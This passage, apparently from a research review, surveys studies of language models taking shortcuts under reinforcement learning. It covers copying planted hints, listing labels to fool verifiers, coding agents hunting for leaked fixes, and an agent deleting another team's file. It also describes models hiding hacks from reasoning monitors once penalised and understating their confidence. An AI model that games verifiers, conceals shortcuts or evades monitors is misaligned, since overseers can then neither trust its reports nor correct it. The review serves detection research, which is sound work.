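All 12 of Young's models were trained with some form of reinforcement learning, and most finished models have also had supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Any of these stages could teach a model to defer to its prompt. Young argues that training methods predict disclosure better than size does, but the models also differ in data, design and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method. Guo and colleagues didn't have the checkpoints they needed to test their account of how training produces the constant shift. Switching reasoning off in Qwen3-8B doesn't provide a baseline either, because the same trained model answers in both modes.

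Hint following doesn't require a reasoning model. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released before its first reasoning model. Its accuracy on AIME problems was 17.5% without a hint, 47.9% when a professor supplied the right answer, and 70.8% when the answer appeared as "restricted data". It mentioned the hint in only 3% or 4% of its responses to these two hints. When the hint gave the answer as a sum to work out, accuracy was 25.5%, so most of the benefit depended on having a number ready to copy.

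Wrong hints did little harm to GPT-4o's accuracy on the same problems. It scored 18.9% with a wrong answer from the professor and 10.0% with one in the restricted data. But Marioriyad and colleagues made the wrong answers by multiplying the right one by a random factor and adding a random number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so GPT-4o could have rejected many of the hints as impossible without solving the problem. The researchers also report accuracy rather than the follow rate, and GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems was already too low to fall much.

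GPT-4o's results make it unlikely that RLVR is the only source of hint following, but they can't show whether RLVR adds to it. Testing that would require comparing a model trained with RLVR to a version with the same fine-tuning and preference training but no RLVR, using the same hints. Few studies of finished models include this comparison, partly because developers rarely release the version without RLVR.

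## Shortcuts that no experimenter planted

Experimenters who plant a hint know where it is and can remove it. Models also use shortcuts that nobody planted, drawing on the data in the problem, the files around it or what they memorized in earlier training. These shortcuts are closer to what happens in real training and use, but their causes are harder to identify, and some are hard to distinguish from legitimate methods.

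### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead answer that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, which only repeats the labels in the prompt.

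A verifier that compares the predicted labels with the given ones accepts both answers. To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues check each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, but colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. Train 0 becomes t1, which still has a red car and goes east. The rule about red cars works on the copy, but the list fails because it doesn't mention any train called t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

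Renaming is similar to replacing a correct hint with a wrong one, except that the model answers only once and only the check changes. The model therefore can't fail the second check because of random variation between runs, which is a common cause of false labels in tests with planted hints.

Some of the shortcuts were lists of eastbound trains. Others were phrased as rules but listed specific cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1", continuing through more named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. But the prompt asks for a rule, so a model that failed to find one might phrase its list as a rule just to match the request.

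### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues ran each model once on 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. These are some of the results, counting a puzzle as solved only if the rule also worked on the renamed copy:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hardest tier solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
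| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumably not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

Five more models without RLVR produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the table supports the weaker claim that every model taking the shortcut had probably been trained with RLVR. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the RLVR labels for the GPT models are presumptions. Two OLMo models that were certainly trained with RLVR never took the shortcut, and GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts.

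The zeros for Ministral are also less informative than they look. The 14-billion-parameter version had a syntax score of 50%. If that means half of its answers were valid logic programs, about 500 were valid and about 470 of those were correct rules, so only about 30 could have been shortcuts. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it wrote nearly 700 valid but wrong answers, none of them shortcuts.

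The two groups differ in more than RLVR. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 mini at high effort wrote about 13,000. Longer reasoning matters within one model, since GPT-5 mini went from no shortcuts to 83 as its effort rose, with no change in training. At higher effort it also solved far more of the hardest puzzles, so the extra reasoning produced both more rules and more shortcuts. Length can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle and took no shortcuts.

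The two larger OLMo models come closest to a before-and-after comparison of training. OLMo 3.1 32B was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo 3 32B under the same setup, and shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy on the easiest tier fell from 99% to 81%, so the longer training changed more than how often the model listed labels.

More than 90% of the shortcuts were in the two hardest tiers, partly because models fail more often there, and a model that finds the rule doesn't need a shortcut. GPT-5 mini at high effort failed about 65 puzzles in the third tier and listed labels in 35% of those failures. In the hardest tier, it failed about 140 and listed labels in 42%. GPT-5 failed more than 180 puzzles across these two tiers but listed labels in only 2% of them, so failure alone doesn't lead every model to the shortcut.

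### Training with a stricter verifier

Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which is much better evidence about the cause. They took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from just before its RLVR stage and trained two copies on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in how they earned reward. One was rewarded if its answer gave the right labels on the original puzzle, and the other only if its answer also worked after renaming.

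Helff and colleagues found that the first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept climbing, while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout.

The released OLMo 3 7B took no shortcuts on these puzzles, even though its developers had used RLVR. The same family of models learned the shortcut when the reward came from a verifier that accepted lists. RLVR alone therefore did not produce the behaviour, which also depended on what the verifier accepted. Helff and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle and one small model, so the effect may not be as strong elsewhere.

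A model that lists labels resembles one that copies a leaked answer, since both skip the reasoning and take something the verifier will accept from the prompt. A stricter check on the answer can reject a list of labels because it is the wrong kind of answer, but the check would still accept a correct answer copied from a hint.

### Coding agents that look for an existing fix

A coding agent can find an answer in its working environment. Developers often build training tasks by restoring an old version of a real software project and asking the agent for a repair that the project later made. If they restore it carelessly, the later repair is still in the environment.

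Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents look for such a repair when there is none to find. The tasks were 20 repairs and small additions from three large open-source projects. Gui removed the later history, cut off the network and let the agents only read files. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

Nearly every model searched for the existing fix. The agents typically tried to solve the task honestly first and searched when they got stuck, starting with the project's history and then moving to more unusual places on the machine. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, were among the simplest. In one run, an agent remembered that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix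 from the code it had.

Gui reports more searching on harder tasks, but measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts. That variation is greatest on tasks a model solves about half the time, not on the hardest ones. A stuck agent also runs more commands of every kind, so it is more likely to run one that counts as a search. Some cases are also ambiguous. Gui accepts that checking the installed software was probably ordinary engineering in a task that required repairing a build failure.

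Gui argues that models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Human programmers also look for existing fixes, so a model could have learned the habit from pretraining text or by imitating other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 worked with the same tools, and Gui flagged it only on the build failure. This suggests differences in training matter, but it does not show which stage is responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly attributed cheating in its cybersecurity tests substantially to training techniques, including alignment training, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

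An old fix left in the environment is a leaked answer that the agent has to search for. A model sees a hint in the prompt without looking for it, so searching is better evidence that a model is inclined to seek out leaked answers. It is weaker evidence about how the model uses an answer once it has one, because in this experiment there was nothing to copy. Whether searching is wrong also depends on the task, since a user who just wants working software might welcome an existing fix.

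### How much cheating rates vary

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models working as agents. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

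Models from a single developer also differ greatly. Gray Swan reports cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developers of these agents presumably all use reinforcement learning with some automatic checks. If so, this wide range means the rest of the training, or the quality of the checks, strongly affects how often an agent cheats.

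Most of this cheating may have little to do with copying answers. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The scenario involved no hint or leaked answer, so a model's cheating rate on this test may be a poor guide to how readily it copies one.

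### Right answers by the wrong method

A model can also skip the intended reasoning without any outside source. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for science and mathematics problems that models had answered correctly by guessing, searching or trying candidate answers instead of doing the derivation the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models judged each solution without seeing the reference answer.

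The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among answers that earned credit on the two harder sets, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

The most common shortcut in physics was asserting a formula without deriving it. In chemistry, it was proposing a likely answer, often from memory, and checking only that it fitted the information given. This check is weak if other answers would also fit.

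Some flagged methods are sound. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was designed to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

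The panel also missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions in a set of 300 that experts had labelled. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But at those error rates, the panel would flag too few solutions only if more than about 30% were shortcuts, and too many if fewer were. Seven of the 11 models had measured rates below 30%, so their figures could be too high. The false-alarm rate must be lower than 17% on easy problems, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions there.

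Ren and colleagues then told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of correct answers with clean reasoning fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the time.

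This comparison works somewhat like removing a hint. If the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, clean successes should have risen, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the models could not have solved most of those problems. That conclusion is less certain because the models were allowed to decline, and they might have given up on problems they could have solved. One version of the instruction did raise clean successes on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2%.

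The results give little support to the idea that RLVR is the main cause of these shortcuts. GPT-4.1, which is not one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had the highest rate. Newer models in the GPT and Gemini families took shortcuts less often than older ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus improved over three versions and then got worse in the fourth. Nobody outside the companies knows how much RLVR each version received, so these trends don't show whether it makes shortcuts more or less common.

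### Training on problems the model has already seen

The candidate answers that models recall and then check come from earlier training. Models can also recall answers during RLVR itself. Developers reuse popular problem sets, so a model may have seen many of the problems and their answers before reinforcement learning begins. If it remembers an answer but not how to derive it, it can still earn the full reward. Gui counted a repair that an agent recalled as honest work, but for a developer who wants to teach reasoning, recall is as much a shortcut as copying.

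Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, studied this under controlled conditions by first having the model memorize answers. They chose about 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 medical questions that the starting model solved at most half the time. They fine-tuned the model mostly on the bare answers, but included worked reasoning for a fifth of the data so that the model wouldn't stop reasoning altogether. Then they used the same problems for reinforcement learning.

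HIPPO uses hints to imitate memorized answers. When the model answers a problem correctly without a hint, it also writes several responses with the correct answer in its prompt. A small judge model compares the reasoning in the unhinted response with the reasoning in each hinted one, and the unhinted response earns an extra reward if it wins more than half of these comparisons. The idea is that a model that starts from the answer tends to write a justification for it, so if the unhinted reasoning looks no better than the hinted reasoning, it probably also started from the answer.

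These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. The first column covers mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Mathematics and general | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Then standard reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Then a judge that scores each response alone | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Then a judge that compares unhinted responses | 53.4 | 49.9 |
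| Then HIPPO | 55.5 | 55.4 |

HIPPO beat standard reinforcement learning by 1.5 points in the first column and 2.4 in medicine. The other two judge methods did worse than standard training, so the comparison with hinted responses seems to matter, not just having a judge. The gains are small, though, and more than half of the medical gain comes from the genetics questions in GPQA, one of six test sets. The untrained model's 25.1% is not a useful baseline. It includes a 12.1% score on MATH-500, which rose to 67.2% after fine-tuning mostly on bare answers. That fine-tuning probably taught the model how to present its answers more than it taught mathematics.

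Lin and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning on familiar problems strengthens recall but does not improve reasoning. In their tests, a strong judge model preferred the model's reasoning from before this training to its reasoning afterwards, at least on the medical training questions. Yet the training evidently taught the model something useful, because it raised average accuracy by 3.2 and 5.6 points on the two collections of tests, which included subjects outside the training data. A third run on problems the model had never seen would have shown how much remembering the problems held it back.

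They also tested whether the model treated the answer as following from the reasoning. For each problem, they added up how improbable the model found the text with the answer before the reasoning, then subtracted the same total for the text with the reasoning first. A large positive difference means that the model found the reasoning-first order more probable. On the familiar problems, the difference was 14.8 in the starting model, 6.1 after fine-tuning and 0.9 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the figures were 13.7, 6.9 and 4.3.

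Most of the fall came from fine-tuning on bare answers, but reinforcement learning lowered the difference by about twice as much on familiar problems as on MATH-500. This supports the claim that rewards strengthened recall. Lin and colleagues treated MATH-500 as unseen, although tests on partial problems suggest that it was in the training data of some Qwen models. If so, the true contrast between familiar and unfamiliar problems could be larger than they measured.

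A hint is an imperfect substitute for memory. It states the answer outright, while a model may remember an answer only partly or confuse it with another. Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to occur together more in hinted reasoning than in reasoning after standard training, which makes bad hinted reasoning easier for a judge to recognise. Researchers also can't delete a memory from a model as they can delete a hint from a prompt, so to detect recall they need new problems, or familiar ones altered so that the answers are different.

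### Gains from random rewards

Memory may also explain part of a surprising result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

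Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the cap that GRPO places on each update. If rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on a token are equally likely and should cancel over many updates, but the cap upsets this balance. Suppose it stops the push once a token's probability has changed by a fifth of its starting value. A token that starts at 10% reaches the cap at 12% or 8%. A token that starts at 90% reaches it at 72% on the way down, but on the way up the cap would be at 108%, which is impossible. Upward pushes on very likely tokens therefore never reach the cap, while downward pushes can, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do.

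One such habit in the Qwen2.5-Math models was to write solutions as program code without running it. The share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards. These models tend to do better at mathematics when they write code, so strengthening the habit could raise their scores without teaching them any new mathematics. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and Shao and colleagues think this is because those models lack a similarly useful habit.

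Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised test answers, since the tests on partial problems suggest that it had already seen much of MATH-500. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adopts this explanation and describes the training as switching the model from general reasoning to recall.

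*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that the cap mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It also argues that memorisation doesn't explain its results, because none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This covers only the training problems, and the model could still have known the answers to the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes another objection to the first explanation, that the bias from the cap is too small to carry a signal and that stronger models outside the Qwen family also improve.

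*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Researchers trained an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that had strings of random tokens in place of questions. When the prompts also included an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results differed sharply. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

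Training must have brought out an ability that the checkpoint already had, because the model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens or memorised answers to questions that had none. It may have done so partly by making the model follow the instructed answer format more reliably. Large gains from random rewards therefore don't require memorisation, though memorisation could still have contributed to the Qwen2.5-Math result, where the benchmark was older than the model.

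Random rewards can't favour copying a hint over solving a problem, because neither earns more. But a developer can mistake the gains from random rewards for better reasoning, just as with gains from hint following. If the gains come from recalling memorised answers, which is close to copying a leaked answer, they should disappear on new problems. If they come from a more effective style of solution, the model will also solve more new problems, although training has taught it no new mathematics.

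*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and adding a control run with uninformative rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by 7.7 points more than uninformative rewards did. That extra gain may not all come from better reasoning, since correct rewards also favour a remembered answer over a failed derivation.

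## What the written reasoning reveals about a shortcut

A developer who doesn't know where a shortcut is can't remove it and run the problem again, but can still examine the chain of thought. A person or another model can read it for signs of copying. An experimenter can also cut it short and make the model answer at once, to see how early the model had its answer.

### Reading the reasoning

A text monitor is a language model that reads another model's reasoning and judges whether the answer came from a shortcut. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

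Hacking a programming task often takes some planning, which a model may write down, but copying a leaked number takes none. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter monitor for mathematics and found that it mostly relied on logical errors in the responses. In one problem, a horse on a chessboard earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and loses one for every move. The leaked answer was 0. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and lose 126, leaving 2, but then concluded that the most it could earn was 0. A monitor can detect that contradiction, but a better-written response would not contain it.

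Larger monitors did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only slightly. Copying by stronger models was also harder to catch, because their reasoning was more convincing. A monitor may therefore become less useful as the model it watches improves.

### TRACE: how early the model can earn the reward

Wang and colleagues propose TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). They cut a response's chain of thought at several points and, at each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer immediately. In mathematics, they sample five answers at each cut and take the share that pass the verifier as the expected reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the fraction of the reasoning kept.

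These invented responses all end in the right answer. The columns give the expected reward after each fraction of the reasoning:

| Response | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Reasoner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Easy problem, no hint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Hint that takes work to use | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

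The area is 0.25 times the sum of four averages, one for each quarter, taken from the rewards at the quarter's two ends. For the copier, this is 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.98. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.45, they would flag the copier but not the reasoner.

In one of the researchers' real examples, the task was to count the irregular triangles formed by a cube's corners, and the leaked answer was 24. The trained model first reached a different number, then appeared to correct itself and answered 24. When the researchers cut its reasoning short, it could already give 24 before doing that work. Without the leak it settled on 48, so the apparent self-correction came from the hint.

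In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. This model copied almost whenever it could, so nearly all the correct answers it didn't copy came from prompts without a leak. TRACE still rose above 0.8 in the run where only a quarter of the training problems leaked the answer.

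Wang and colleagues also tried to use TRACE to find an unknown leak. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the number in front of the problem, but failed to do so when the text monitor sorted the responses. But the researchers had told the model in its instructions that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that the scores separated the two kinds of prompt, but it's weak evidence that a developer could find a leak without knowing what to look for.

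### ConfLens: how early the model commits

TRACE needs a verifier and many sampled answers. ConfLens, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs neither. At the end of each reasoning step, it makes the model start its answer and looks at the probabilities for the next token. Its measure of confidence is

confidence = sum over tokens i of p_i × log p_i

Confidence is the negative of the entropy, so it is zero when one token has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads across tokens. If one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, confidence is −0.13. With four equally likely tokens, it is −1.39. ConfLens takes the area under the confidence curve, and a high score means that confidence became high early.

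ConfLens ignores whether the answer is correct, so it can detect commitment to a wrong hint as well as a right one. But it uses only the first token of the answer. If every answer to a task starts with the same symbol, the model will appear committed before the rest of the answer is settled.

Zhang and colleagues compared ConfLens with TRACE and a GPT-4o monitor on three small models. These are averages across the models. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random shortcut above a random honest response, so guessing gives 0.5:

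| Task and hint | Monitor, F1 | TRACE, F1 | ConfLens, F1 | TRACE, AUROC | ConfLens, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer as problem number | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, professor's opinion | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Programming, unlabelled answer | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Programming, professor's opinion | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

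If half the responses are shortcuts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.67, so scores around 0.6 are less impressive than they look. Both methods clearly work on mathematics problems with disguised answers, which the models had learned to copy during training. They are much weaker on programming tasks and on the professor's opinion, which the models had no special training to follow. Some of the errors there probably come from labels that are wrong by chance.

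ConfLens was about 15 times faster than TRACE on average, which matters if a developer wants to check every response in a training run.

Asking a model how confident it was didn't work as a way to detect shortcuts. On mathematics problems with disguised answers, the two versions of this method had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.44, so the models tended to report less confidence when they took the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, meaning the models understated their confidence. But the responses they label as shortcuts come mostly from problems the model can't solve unaided, so the low confidence might be honest.

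### Early answers that aren't copied

A model that knows the answer to an easy problem can give it wherever its reasoning is cut off, as in the third row of the invented example. TRACE would flag that response even though the prompt contained no hint, and it would also flag an answer remembered from earlier training. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained models on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles. The models came to rely less on their reasoning, probably because they could guess among the possible answers.

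Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to keep writing after it has settled on an answer, which raises its score on every kind of problem. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained model with its starting model on questions known to contain no loopholes, but they haven't tested the correction. The threshold is also too high if the starting model already follows hints, as many released models do.

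Hints that take work to use cause the opposite error. Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made other hints up to three steps long. Qwen2.5-7B took longer to learn to use the longer hints, but its reward eventually approached 1 in every case. If working out the hint takes up most of the response, expected reward rises late, and the response can be mistaken for honest reasoning, as in the last row of the example. A text monitor works better here because the model has to write the calculation down. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught copying from these longer hints but missed it when the hint gave the answer directly.

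### Disclosure during ordinary RLVR

Monitors that read a model's text work better if the model discloses what influenced it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning can make models use hints more without a proportional rise in how often their reasoning mentions them. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined earlier reports that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves disclosure as a by-product. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only correctness and format.

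The main tests added hints to questions, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor read the reasoning. The monitor's score was the share of hint-influenced responses it caught multiplied by the share of other responses it cleared, so catching 70% and clearing 90% gives 0.63. Unlike F1, this score is zero for a monitor that flags every response.

These are the average changes for the two models on science, programming and general questions:

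| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because each is the best of several checkpoints, so chance alone would tend to produce a positive number. The differences between datasets are more informative. Training on precise instruction-following helped most, while training on science made Qwen3-4B's reasoning harder to monitor on some tests. Improved task performance did not reliably improve disclosure.

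The smaller model's average score was also lower after training on hard mathematics problems (0.21) than on easy ones (0.39). Developers have the most reason to add hints to hard problems, so disclosure may be weakest where models are most likely to copy. Allowing longer responses during training lowered the score too, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention, the weight they give to earlier tokens when producing new ones. Checkpoints that were easier to monitor tended to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and often attended less to their reasoning while answering. A model could therefore mention a hint more often simply because it attends more to the prompt, without its reasoning having any more effect on the answer. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense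 of security.

A more direct check was to change the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model. These are correlations across checkpoints of two models, so they can't establish what caused the gains.

### Training models to admit that they used a cue

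Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to admit when a cue influenced its answer, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded following cues. Afterward, the model followed cues without admitting it in 6% of its responses. The figure was 88% for a model without the extra fine-tuning and 99% for a version first trained to resist cues.

The fine-tuning made the shortcut visible but no less common. That is still useful, because a developer can find and remove responses that mention using a cue. But mentioning the cue did not reduce the model's reward. If the developer lowers the reward for responses that mention it, responses that use the shortcut without mentioning it will get a higher reward than those that do.

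### Google's penalty on discussed shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

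If hacks also became 26% more common, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Disclosed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while undisclosed hacks rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted mentions of hacking would have seen a decrease even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model's training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

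In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that adding a text monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. Under strong optimisation, however, the agents learned to hide their intentions from the monitor. Wang and colleagues expect the same if developers penalise high TRACE scores, because a model could learn to hold back a copied answer until the end of its reasoning.

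### Whether RLVR makes the reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning with causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning after every token and record p_k, the probability of the model's eventual answer given the first k tokens. They compare this with p_T, the probability given all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

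JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the answer's probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 100% for the second half, CIR is about 0.26. If the probability for the first half is 90% instead, CIR is about 0.02, because the reasoning changed the probability very little. A copier would have a low CIR and a high TRACE score. CIR tracks whatever answer the model gives, so it also works for wrong answers.

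Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outside reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. They delete every mention of the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to predict it, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases where the two predictions match. The test is lenient because the predictions can match even when both are wrong.

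Ordinary RLVR lowered SR on 17 of the 40 tasks and CIR on 19. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model had nearly always settled on its answer before it reasoned. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer directly, to test whether it needed its reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average than training with reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points better. The low scores therefore occurred mostly on tasks where writing out reasoning gave no benefit.

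No task contained a planted hint, so a low CIR isn't evidence of copying. A detector based on early answers could therefore flag many responses from ordinary RLVR. Wang and colleagues had a more encouraging result in mathematics, where the TRACE score of Qwen2.5-3B fell when they trained it with GRPO on clean problems. This suggests that the model came to need more of its reasoning. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a model can't easily guess the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem.

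### Two ways to make the reasoning matter more

Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. They trained it on the reasoning in these explanations but left the final answers out of the training target. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 with no examples. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% in the runs with the most examples. Some of that gain must come from methods the model learned from o3-mini, so it doesn't show that dependence on reasoning raises accuracy by itself.

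Their other remedy needs no expert explanations. They added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Rewarding one tended to raise the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could raise SR just by restating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed SR with such restatements deleted, and the gains remained.

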